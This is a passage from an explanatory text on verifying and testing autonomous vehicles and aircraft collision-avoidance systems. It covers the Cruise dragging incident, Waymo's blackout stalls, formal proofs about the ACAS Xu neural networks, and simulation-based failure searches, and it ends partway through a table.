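Remote staff could not prevent the dragging. The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second before it moved again, and it was already pulling over when they connected, within five seconds. Koopman recommends that after a collision the car wait briefly for remote advice and not move until the system knows where every vulnerable road user is, including under the car. This would block the lane for a while, and Koopman suspects that criticism of robotaxis stranded in traffic may have encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly.

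The car finally stopped because the pedestrian's body made its wheels turn at different speeds. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 m. The wheel-speed check helped because it didn't depend on recognising a person, although nobody had designed it to find someone under the car.

It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that a braking command sent as she landed in the lane would have prevented contact, but concluded that avoidance might not have been possible and that a human driver would probably have hit her. The robotaxi sent the command 0.53 seconds after she landed. At 8.2 m/s with 6.5 m to go, it would have needed to brake at about 5 m/s² if it had reacted instantly. After a half-second delay, as in the RSS example, it would have needed about 14 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

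Earlier caution would have made a bigger difference. The robotaxi sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the model already predicted that her path and the Nissan's could meet. But the planner only checked whether either path would cross the robotaxi's own. A validation layer that made the same check would have approved the trajectory.

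The evidence comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the public version of its analysis is heavily redacted. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the law firm behind the main report represented both Cruise and GM, and that the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Still, the account of the pull-over is more credible because it reflects badly on Cruise's own design. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, accusing the company of failing to tell regulators about the dragging.

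### When a whole fleet asks for help

A stopped car can also cause harm, especially if many others stop too. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights there went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

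Sometimes, however, a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that its choice was safe. Waymo said in a filing to California's utilities regulator that these requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 pm and that replies took longer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and began parking the cars or calling them back to their depots.

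Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, describes this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but one car can stop several times, so fewer cars may have been involved. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars. At a city hearing, officials showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymos.

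Waymo gave a consistent explanation of the cause in its public statement, its filing and its testimony at the hearing, which The Voice of San Francisco reported. All three accounts come from the company, but the timing of the stalls supports them. The cars had few problems in the first hours, when many signals were already dark, so the confirmation backlog, rather than the dark signals alone, explains why they stalled later.

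A backlog of help requests can form quickly. Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If 3,000 cars each ask for help once every half hour, 100 requests arrive a minute and the agents keep up. But if 600 cars in a blacked-out city ask within the same minute, the last one waits more than four minutes, even if no other car needs help. The waiting cars block the road for everyone else.

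The average workload is a poor guide to such a day, because many cars can need help for the same reason. If each of 1,000 cars needed help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, about ten would need it at any moment, and rarely more than 20. But a power cut can leave hundreds of cars needing help at once. A software update or a map error could do the same, since the whole fleet may share it.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. After the December failure, it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes some human checks, so the safety of those crossings depends more on the learned driver. Adding more agents would preserve the checks, but most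 of the agents would have little to do on ordinary days.

Remote staff can't solve every problem of this kind. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) describes dozens of Waymos stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power, and a car with a flat battery has to be towed. The mayor then asked California for standards on how robotaxis should operate during emergencies and major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). That November, state regulators ordered Waymo off California's freeways after incidents in construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

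In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after the blackout, regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could also bring down the mobile network that the cars use to request advice, and block the roads that recovery crews need. Waymo said in 2020 that its cars don't need a constant connection to operate safely. A car may fit that description if it stops at a junction to wait for a reply that can't arrive, but it could block an ambulance there.

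## Proving properties of the network in aircraft collision avoidance

The networks that drive robotaxis take in too much data for anyone to check every situation they could meet. The networks proposed for aircraft collision avoidance are much smaller, some with only five inputs, and researchers have proved statements about their output that hold across whole ranges of inputs. These proofs show what formal verification can establish about a learned controller and what it leaves open.

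Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsors the development of its successor, a family of systems called ACAS X. ACAS Xa is for large crewed aircraft and gives only vertical advice. ACAS Xu is for drones and can also advise turns. Once a second, its turning logic picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second. The aim is to prevent near midair collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

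### How dynamic programming fills the table

The advice in ACAS X comes from a calculation, not from trial and error. Its designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, with a heavy penalty for a near collision and a light one for an alert. They also specify the probability of each next state, so a computer can work out the value of every advisory by dynamic programming. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the rule:

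Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the score of advisory a in state s, R is the immediate reward, and T is the probability of reaching state s′ a second later. The maximum is the score of the best advisory in that next state, and the sum covers all possible next states. The program starts with every score at zero and repeats the update until the scores converge.

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a near collision and 1 point for an alert. Just before two aircraft pass, flying straight leads to a near collision 0.5% of the time and turning 0.1% of the time. Flying straight then scores −5 on average and turning −2, so the system advises a turn. If the chances were 0.05% and 0.01%, the scores would be −0.5 and −1.1, and the system would give no alert. Like the penalty for spilling water from the tank, these penalties determine how much risk is tolerated, so even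 a perfectly calculated table allows some risk of collision.

The results fill a table with one score for each advisory in each state. Seven variables describe the state: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Irfan, Julian and colleagues describe the table for a prototype of ACAS sXu, the variant for small drones, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. The table covers 20 distances, 41 bearings, 41 headings, 6 speeds for the drone, 12 for the intruder, 10 times and 5 previous advisories, for a total of 121 million states.

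For ACAS Xu, dynamic programming produced a table of scores that took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers made the table 180 times smaller by removing grid points where the scores changed smoothly. That left 120 million states with five scores each, which take up 2.4 GB at four bytes per score. A laptop could easily hold this table, but certified aircraft computers often have much less memory.

### From 2.4 GB to 2.4 MB

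*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to shrink the table further. One used no learning and merged parts of the table that were similar or mirror images. Its most faithful version still needed 813 MB, and its smallest, at 173 MB, alerted more often than the original table.

The neural network had seven inputs, one for each state variable, and five outputs, one for each advisory's score. It had six hidden layers and about 600,000 parameters, which fit in 2.4 MB. The network learned to imitate the lookup table of scores, so engineers knew the intended answer at every grid point. They rarely have such a complete reference for a learned controller.

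Small errors can still change the advice. Suppose the best advisory scores 10 and the next best 10.5, where lower is better. If the network overestimates the first by 0.3 and underestimates the second by 0.3, the scores become 10.3 and 10.2, and the order reverses. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another look better. Trained this way, the network reproduced 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72–74% under ordinary training. It still ranked a different advisory best in about 2% of all states, or roughly 2.5 million.

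They then simulated 1.5 million encounters, with sensor noise, and weighted each by how likely it was to occur.

| Outcome | Table | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Near midair collisions per million encounters | 155 | 127 |
| Encounters with an alert | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Encounters with a reversed turn | 0.74% | 0.69% |

The network did slightly better than the table it was copying. The table uses the scores of the nearest grid point, so its advice changes in jagged steps, which the network smooths out. In one encounter, the network advised a left turn slightly earlier than the table, which was enough to avoid a near collision. But Julian and colleagues caution that the simulations focused on near misses, so the network's lower alert rate may not hold in ordinary traffic.

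A later version replaced the single network with 45 small ones to speed up the calculation. Each network covers one combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each has five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden neurons, and together they take up less than 3 MB. Most of the proofs about ACAS Xu concern these 45 networks.

### Tables in the standard, networks in research

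Some websites give the impression that aircraft already use the networks. The International Federation of Airworthiness, for example, states that modern implementations compress the table with deep neural networks. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* says that ACAS Xu "originally" consisted of lookup tables, but then says only that networks can replace them.

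The standard for ACAS Xu appears to be based on lookup tables. A meeting agenda from RTCA (2021), the US standards body, lists the standard for approval in September 2020 as DO-386 in the United States and ED-275 in Europe. One volume describes the algorithms. Its published scope, in EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), refers readers elsewhere for how the lookup tables are optimised and does not mention neural networks. Later research also treats the table as the standard. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy*, for instance, contrasts its approach with attempts to compress "the standard table".

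The scope gives manufacturers freedom in how they implement the algorithms, provided the output is as intended. This does not plainly rule out a network, but one that changed the best advisory in 2% of states would have trouble meeting that condition. Irfan and colleagues report that engineers had flight-tested the table version of ACAS sXu and planned to do the same with a network. On this evidence, the neural version is a research prototype and is not in service.

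### What Reluplex proved

Simulated encounters test a network at separate points and can miss a bad advisory between them. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that can rule out such advisories. Given a property of the network and a range of inputs, the program searches for an input in that range that violates the property. If none exists, the property holds for the whole range.

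The difficulty comes from the neurons' activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Without it, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, which computers solve easily. A ReLU is linear in each of its two cases, so a program can split the problem and solve each case separately. Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 10, and two ReLUs:

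y = max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 3)

To prove that y never exceeds 2, the program can consider four cases.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Range of x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Active | Zero | 1 to 3 | x − 1, so at most 2 |
| Active | Active | 3 to 10 | 2 |
| Zero | Active | None | Impossible |

These cases cover infinitely many values of x. But each extra ReLU doubles the number of cases, and 300 ReLUs give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It extends the simplex method for linear problems, which is unrelated to the Simplex architecture, and at first allows a ReLU's output not to match its input. It repairs these mismatches one by one and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network. In the example, x ≤ 1 means that the second ReLU can't be active.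 In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs often made it unnecessary to split the others.

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the drone. It applies when

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- the intruder's bearing is within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead,
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite,
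- the drone flies at 980 feet a second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

"Clear of conflict" must not be the best-scoring advisory for any such input. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours of computing and with about 52,000 splits.

Other properties gave mixed results. Reluplex ran out of time on one that barred strong turns when vertical separation was large. It found a counterexample to another, an input where the network's advice was inconsistent with the table, and the team planned to retrain the network. A third property failed in 35 networks, but the team decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. That decision shows that verification depends heavily on choosing the right property. Katz and colleagues monitored their program's rounding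 errors, but acknowledge that these errors keep the proofs from being a full guarantee.

### Correct advice that comes too late

The network satisfies the property about the head-on intruder, but that does not prevent a collision. The two aircraft start at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet a second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the drone sideways by about 22 feet. Even with the largest offsets in bearing and heading that the property allows, the aircraft pass within 200 feet of each other. If they are at the same altitude, that is a near midair collision whatever the network advises.

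Whether the drone avoids the intruder depends on what the network advised 20 or 30 seconds earlier, and on how the aircraft moved after each advisory. A network that alternated between advising left and right turns could also satisfy the property every second, but the drone would fly almost straight. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks. Proving that the aircraft stay apart requires a closed-loop analysis, which includes the motion of both aircraft and every later advisory.

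### Collisions found in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the 45 networks were safe in the closed loop across their whole operating range. They favoured the networks by assuming perfect sensors, drones that follow every advisory instantly and exactly, and intruders that fly straight at constant speed. A collision under these assumptions cannot be caused by a noisy sensor or a slow pilot.

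Their method rounds the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet a second and 1.5 degrees. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so the program can run the network on each one and doesn't need to analyse its ReLUs. It then works backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all possible near collisions into small groups, about 1.27 million in total.
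2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each advisory.
3. Keep only the positions from which the network would really have issued that advisory.
4. Repeat until no positions remain, which means that group is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system starts to operate.

In the second case, the program has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision. It replays the encounter on the original network without rounding. If the replay doesn't end in a collision, the program uses finer steps and tries again.

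The search usually took less than a minute to find collisions that also occurred without rounding. In one, a slow drone began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but the intruder still hit it. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range or a "do not turn" advisory might help. In another case, a drone was already moving away from the path of an intruder approaching from behind, but the network turned it back into that path, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

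A safety measure based on averages can hide such cases. Designers often compare the number of near collisions with and without the system, so a system that prevents a hundred and causes one scores well.

Random simulation rarely finds collisions. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the same number that Julian and colleagues had used. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch produced 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft were converging in altitude, a hundred batches produced about seven collisions in total, so most batches contained none. Guided searches, such as adaptive stress testing, look for failures more efficiently.

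Most of the collisions in the random same-altitude encounters involved extreme speeds. The drone averaged about 90 mph and the intruder about 680 mph, which is faster than airliners cruise. The networks were trained for these speeds, but they may be rare in real traffic. The backward search also found collisions at less extreme speeds, including one with an intruder at 266 mph. In that encounter, the advice changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder passed directly behind the drone and the numerical value of its bearing jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

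The collisions show that the prototype networks were unsafe. The researchers did not run the same search on the original table, so it is unclear whether compression introduced the fault or the table already had it.

### Safety proofs for narrower conditions

Bak and Tran proved that the same networks, with rounded inputs, do avoid collisions if the drone's speed is restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second. At 964 feet a second, just below that range, they found another collision. Anyone relying on the proof would have to build the rounding into their system. The proof also checks the separation only once a second, although they say the method can be extended to continuous time.

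Julian and Kochenderfer work forwards instead. They divide the possible encounters into small cells and use a verification tool to find every advisory the network could issue anywhere in each cell. From the aircraft's permitted accelerations or turn rates, they calculate which cells each advisory could lead to a second later. They repeat this until they reach a near collision or the set of reachable cells stops changing. If that set contains no near collision, the aircraft will never nearly collide under the stated assumptions.

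The calculation deliberately includes more outcomes than can really occur, so a proof of safety is valid, but a near collision that it finds may be a false alarm. Bak and Tran's search confirms each collision by replaying it.

| Analysis | Networks | Drone speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bak and Tran | Early ACAS Xu | 100–1,200 | 0–1,200 | Collisions |
| Bak and Tran | Early ACAS Xu, rounded inputs | 1,000–1,200 | 0–1,200 | Safe |
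| Bak and Tran | Early ACAS Xu, rounded inputs | 200 | 185 | Safe |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | HorizontalCAS, a simplified research system | 200 | 185 | Safe |
| Irfan and colleagues | ACAS sXu prototype | 186 | 142 | Safe |

The last two proofs assume that the intruder flies straight and the drone turns at exact rates. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove their original HorizontalCAS networks safe when they allowed for slightly inexact turns. They then trained more cautious networks that alerted more often, and proved those safe with turn-rate errors of up to 0.2 degrees a second. They could not prove safety with position errors of 5%, or when the intruder was as fast as the drone. No method could guarantee safety unconditionally, because an intruder that can match the drone's manoeuvres can chase it into a collision. Any proof therefore has to assume limits on what the intruder does,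 just as a safe following distance for cars assumes limits on what other drivers do.

In VerticalCAS, a similar research system that advises climbs and descents, a three-second delay in the pilot's response made near collisions reachable. A pilot still following an old order to climb could rise past an intruder just above, and the network would then reverse its advice, over and over. The safety proof succeeded only after Julian and Kochenderfer added a hand-written rule that overrides the network to block a second reversal.

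The results for ACAS sXu also show that errors at individual inputs need not make the whole system unsafe. Irfan and colleagues checked whether each network's advice stayed the same throughout regions where the table gives only one advisory. For the worst network, it did in only 67% of the volume tested, yet their closed-loop proof still held. When they allowed turn-rate errors of 0.1 degrees a second, they could prove a separation of 819 feet for the networks but only 410 feet for the table, too little to rule out a near collision.

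### Keeping the table where the network disagrees

Engineers can prove that the network agrees with the table, and keep the table wherever the two disagree, instead of proving that the network is safe. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) presents a hybrid design that works this way.

The designers divide the possible encounters into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points in the table. A box passes if every advisory the network could issue inside it matches one the table gives at a corner. A fast verification tool resolves the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower, exact tools such as Reluplex take two to three days to check the rest. The designers list the boxes that fail and store the table's scores for them. In flight, a small program uses the table if the current encounter falls in a listed box and the network otherwise.

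The list took up 974 kB for the networks Katz and colleagues had studied, but only about 4 kB for networks that Damour and colleagues trained to match the table more closely. Storing either list would still preserve most of the memory saving.

In a Simplex architecture, the monitor has to detect danger early enough for the fallback to recover. The hybrid's switch doesn't have to do this, because the designers have already worked out where to use the table. The hybrid depends on the proof to establish which parts of the table to keep. The proof also allows the network's safety argument to take most of its evidence from years of work on the table, so the network doesn't need a separate argument of its own. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) developed this argument further, using a draft aviation standard for machine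 learning.

The demonstration covered only aircraft at the same altitude, with the drone at 438 feet a second and the intruder at 414. This took 304,000 boxes. Covering the other speeds would take about 37 million boxes. At the same pace, the exact tools would need about eight months, although many computers could share the work.

The network can also agree with the table within each box and still behave differently from it. If the table gives "clear of conflict" at one corner and "weak left" at another, the network may switch between them anywhere in the box. In the simulation by Julian and colleagues, a slightly earlier turn changed a near collision into a safe pass, but the box test would equally allow a slightly later turn.

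### Proofs about the real tables

The hybrid can be only as safe as the table it copies, and researchers have examined the table too. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) analysed an ACAS X controller in table form. In that title, "hybrid system" means a mathematical model that combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. According to Katz and colleagues, the work aimed to identify regions of the input space where collisions cannot occur.

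For a simple example of such a region, suppose an intruder is flying level at the drone's altitude, and the drone receives an order to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If it accelerates at 8.33 feet per second squared, it reaches that rate in three seconds and after t seconds has climbed 25t − 37.5 feet. The drone needs 100 feet of separation, so the order is safe only if at least 5.5 seconds remain before the aircraft pass. A proof of this formula covers every moment and every starting distance without simulating them.

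The table can then be checked against the formula. If the table's best advisory in some state is that climb and only five seconds remain, the advice comes too late. Jeannin and colleagues compared their results with a version of the real ACAS X and found cases where its advice conflicted with their safety theorem. The comparison does not show how often these cases occur, and in some of them no advisory may have been safe. But it gave the designers specific entries to examine, which an average over simulated encounters does not.

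Other researchers are trying to apply such proofs to networks directly. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer present a way to reuse results from control theory to verify neural network controllers over unlimited time in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. For the network-plus-table design, a proof about the table might be enough, provided it held for every advisory the table gives at the corners of a box, wherever in the box the aircraft was.

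## Searching for failures in simulation

Bak and Tran's backward search suits the small ACAS Xu networks, but a robotaxi's software takes in far too much data for this method. Engineers instead run the software in a simulator and look for situations where it fails. If the simulator is accurate, any failure they find is worth investigating. A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret.

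### Setting up a test

Engineers start by choosing scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo draws on crash databases, recorded driving and a systematic analysis of how road users, manoeuvres and road layouts can combine. But crash reports contain little detail about how vehicles moved before the impact, ordinary driving includes few emergencies, and such an analysis covers only elements that engineers thought of. Test drives add cases that nobody planned. When a safety driver takes over, engineers can simulate what the car would have done otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists the collisions that these simulations predicted.

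Engineers next set a safety requirement. ISO 34502, the international standard for scenario-based evaluation of automated driving, describes two ways to do this. Engineers can specify a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour, or require the car to prevent any accident that a competent and careful driver would prevent. A related standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when the software fails to recognise a pedestrian. Engineers who follow it should cover as many known hazardous scenarios as they can.

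The simulation then has to run in a closed loop, so that other road users react to what the software does. Suppose a robotaxi drove past a parked van in a recording, and the new software brakes there instead. In a closed loop, the simulated driver behind responds to the braking, whereas in a plain replay the car behind carries on as recorded and passes through the robotaxi. The test should also include the complete driving software because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, a strong benchmark score for one model does not show that the whole system behaves correctly.

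A program scores each simulated run. Engineers can then search for scenarios with worse scores, and repeat some of the tests with real vehicles to check the simulator.

### Falsification

Falsification is an automated search for a situation in which a system breaks a stated requirement. It needs a score that is positive when the system meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't. The search program changes the scenario step by step to make this score as low as possible.

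Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the road a distance D ahead of a car travelling at speed v. The car takes a time τ to respond, then brakes at a rate b, and it must stop at least 1 metre short of the pedestrian. The score is the distance to spare:

score = D − vτ − v²/(2b) − 1

The table uses a distance of 30 m and a speed of 12 m/s.

| Conditions | Response time | Braking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
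| Dry road, clear view | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 11 m |
| Wet road | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 5 m |
| Glare delays detection | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 5 m |
| Wet road and glare | 1 s | 4 m/s² | −1 m |

The scores show that water and glare each reduce the margin by 6 m, so the search tries them together. A pass-or-fail test would not reveal this, because the first three runs would all get the same result.

Real driving software has no such formula, so the program has to run a simulation to get each score. The scores may also rise and fall irregularly, so a search that only moves to lower scores can get stuck at a scenario that is closer to failure than similar scenarios but still safe. Some methods, such as simulated annealing, occasionally accept a higher score to get past such points.

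### The most likely way to fail

The lowest score doesn't always identify the most useful failure. If a pedestrian jumps out 2 metres ahead, the score is very low, but no car could stop in time. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Let xₜ be the disturbance at step t, such as a gust of wind or another driver's turn, and let sₜ be the state of the simulation. The search aims to

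maximise ∏ p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to a failure at the end

where p(xₜ | sₜ) expresses how likely that disturbance is in that state.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to search for failures by controlling the surroundings of the car or aircraft under test. At each step, the policy receives the logarithm of p as its reward. At the end, it receives a bonus if there was a failure or, if there was none, a penalty equal to the distance by which the vehicles missed each other.

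Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. A single event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 contributes −6.9, while three events, each with a probability of 1 in 20, contribute −9.0 in total. If either sequence would cause a crash, the search ranks the first higher because it is eight times as likely.

### Near collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, while the FAA was still developing it. They received a compiled program and couldn't see its internal state. Their method only requires running the program and observing the result, so it would also work for a neural network.

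The starting positions for encounters between two aircraft came from a statistical model of US radar data and were chosen to favour those likely to lead to a near collision. The simulated sensors were perfect. Pilots obeyed every advisory, but took five seconds to respond to the first and usually three for later ones. The search controlled their turns throughout, and their climbs and descents whenever they weren't following an advisory. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which uses more of its runs on the sequences that have looked most promising so far.

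The team also searched for encounters that only one of two systems could handle, comparing ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS.

| Search | Starting positions | Positions that led to a near collision |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS succeeds | 2,700 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X succeeds | 2,700 | 22 |

The search deliberately steered the aircraft towards near collisions, so these figures don't measure collision risk. Large sets of simulated encounters give a better comparison. In one set of 75 million, near collisions occurred in 3.6 encounters per 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 with TCAS. But random simulation was poor at producing examples to study, and found no near collisions when given the same computing time as the tree search.

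Most of the failures had several causes. In one, a pilot was ordered to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. In some encounters with three aircraft, all three received the same instruction and converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this weakness, which came from coordinating aircraft in pairs, and were working on it.

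The results went to the ACAS X developers and contributed to the certification case, but Lee and colleagues don't link any particular design change to them. They also explain why designers might leave some failures in place. Issuing advisories earlier would help when a pilot suddenly climbs or dives towards another aircraft, but would also cause more unnecessary alerts. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), engineers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X, alternating between simulation and changes to its logic.

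In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues later applied the method to a prototype of ACAS sXu. They replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which performed significantly better. They note that random testing often needs experts to steer it towards likely failures, which is a drawback for independent testers who need to find problems nobody foresaw.

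### Counting rare failures

Adaptive stress testing shows how a system can fail, but not how often it will. Random simulation can estimate the rate, at a price. If a failure has a small probability p, the relative error of an estimate from N random runs is about

1/√(Np)

Np is the expected number of failures, so getting the error down to 10% requires about 100 failures. If the probability of failure is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. At one second per run, a single computer would need more than three years, and engineers would have to start again after each software update.

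Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous events more common in the simulation, then correcting for the change. Each failure counts as p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of that run in reality and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation.

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only if the pedestrian steps out suddenly and glare hides them. The two events are independent, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the simulator makes each happen half the time, a quarter of the runs end in a collision. To correct for this, each collision is given a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 4 in a million. A quarter of that is one in a million, the true probability of a collision. About 300 runs are now enough to estimate it with a 10% error.

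The shortcut only works for failures that the altered simulation makes more common. Suppose the car also hits someone once in a million runs because of a map error, and the altered simulation leaves that probability unchanged. The 300 runs would almost certainly not include one of these crashes. The estimate would stay near one in a million, apparently accurate to within 10%, although the true rate was two in a million.

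The correction also needs realistic values of p(x). For aircraft, engineers fitted models to nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. For new types of aircraft they may have too little data, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* says they must then rely on expert knowledge.

In "Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles", published in *Nature* in 2023, Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train simulated drivers to make hazardous manoeuvres around an automated car at critical moments. They weighted the results to keep the estimated crash rate unbiased. They also removed uneventful moments from the training data, because the simulated drivers could learn nothing from them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites this work and a later project, TeraSim,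 which uses generative simulation to find unsafe events that engineers don't yet know about.

### Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver

Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing covers emergencies that other road users cause, such as by running a red light. It compares Waymo's car with NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict, a level of attention no real driver sustains. The test also scores NIEON on the best result from braking, swerving left or swerving right, while a human would have to choose one.

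Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo tested its software in more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. It sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. The software had to match or beat NIEON in every group, on both the number of collisions and the number with a substantial risk of serious injury, and it did. Judging each group separately prevented good results with turning cars from hiding bad ones with cyclists. Waymo can make the test harder by giving NIEON a faster response, and it sets a stricter standard for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles.

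The result doesn't predict a crash rate, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur on the road. The test also leaves out sensor failures and any second collision caused by swerving into another lane. Its injury score depends on the impact, so it would not count a manoeuvre like the one that dragged a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi.

Waymo checked its set of scenarios against 419 simulated collisions from test drives in which a safety driver had taken over. The set didn't cover 106 of them, or 25%. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unfamiliar way. Waymo added scenarios to fill the gaps, and Kusano and colleagues argue that this process converges on a representative set. One review can't establish that, because the share of collisions not covered would have to fall from one review to the next.

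Each software version faces the same scenarios, so the versions are easy to compare. A search that adapts to each version's weaknesses would produce a different test every time. Waymo uses other methods to look for unknown failures, including running new software on large amounts of recorded driving. But developers can also use the fixed tests during development and may end up tuning the software to them, which weakens the evidence, as training on recreated falls does for Spot.

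The scores also need interpretation. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version had more simulated collisions than the old one because it braked hard where the old version had passed close by. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it because the results for that group still met the standard.

Despite these limits, the tests were important to the safety argument. Emergencies are so rare in test driving that Waymo couldn't have collected thousands of them on the road before removing the driver. Without simulation and test tracks, it would have had little evidence of how the car would respond in an emergency.

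### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of real crashes. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations.

In 52 of the simulations, the software replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and it avoided every collision. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) attributes this to obeying the rules of the road, such as stopping at red lights. In the other 39, the software had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided the collision in 82% of these and reduced its severity in 10%. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit its car from behind, as in the original crash.

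These figures alone don't show whether a good human driver would have done as well. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compares the software with NIEON in 16 emergencies.

| Result in 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
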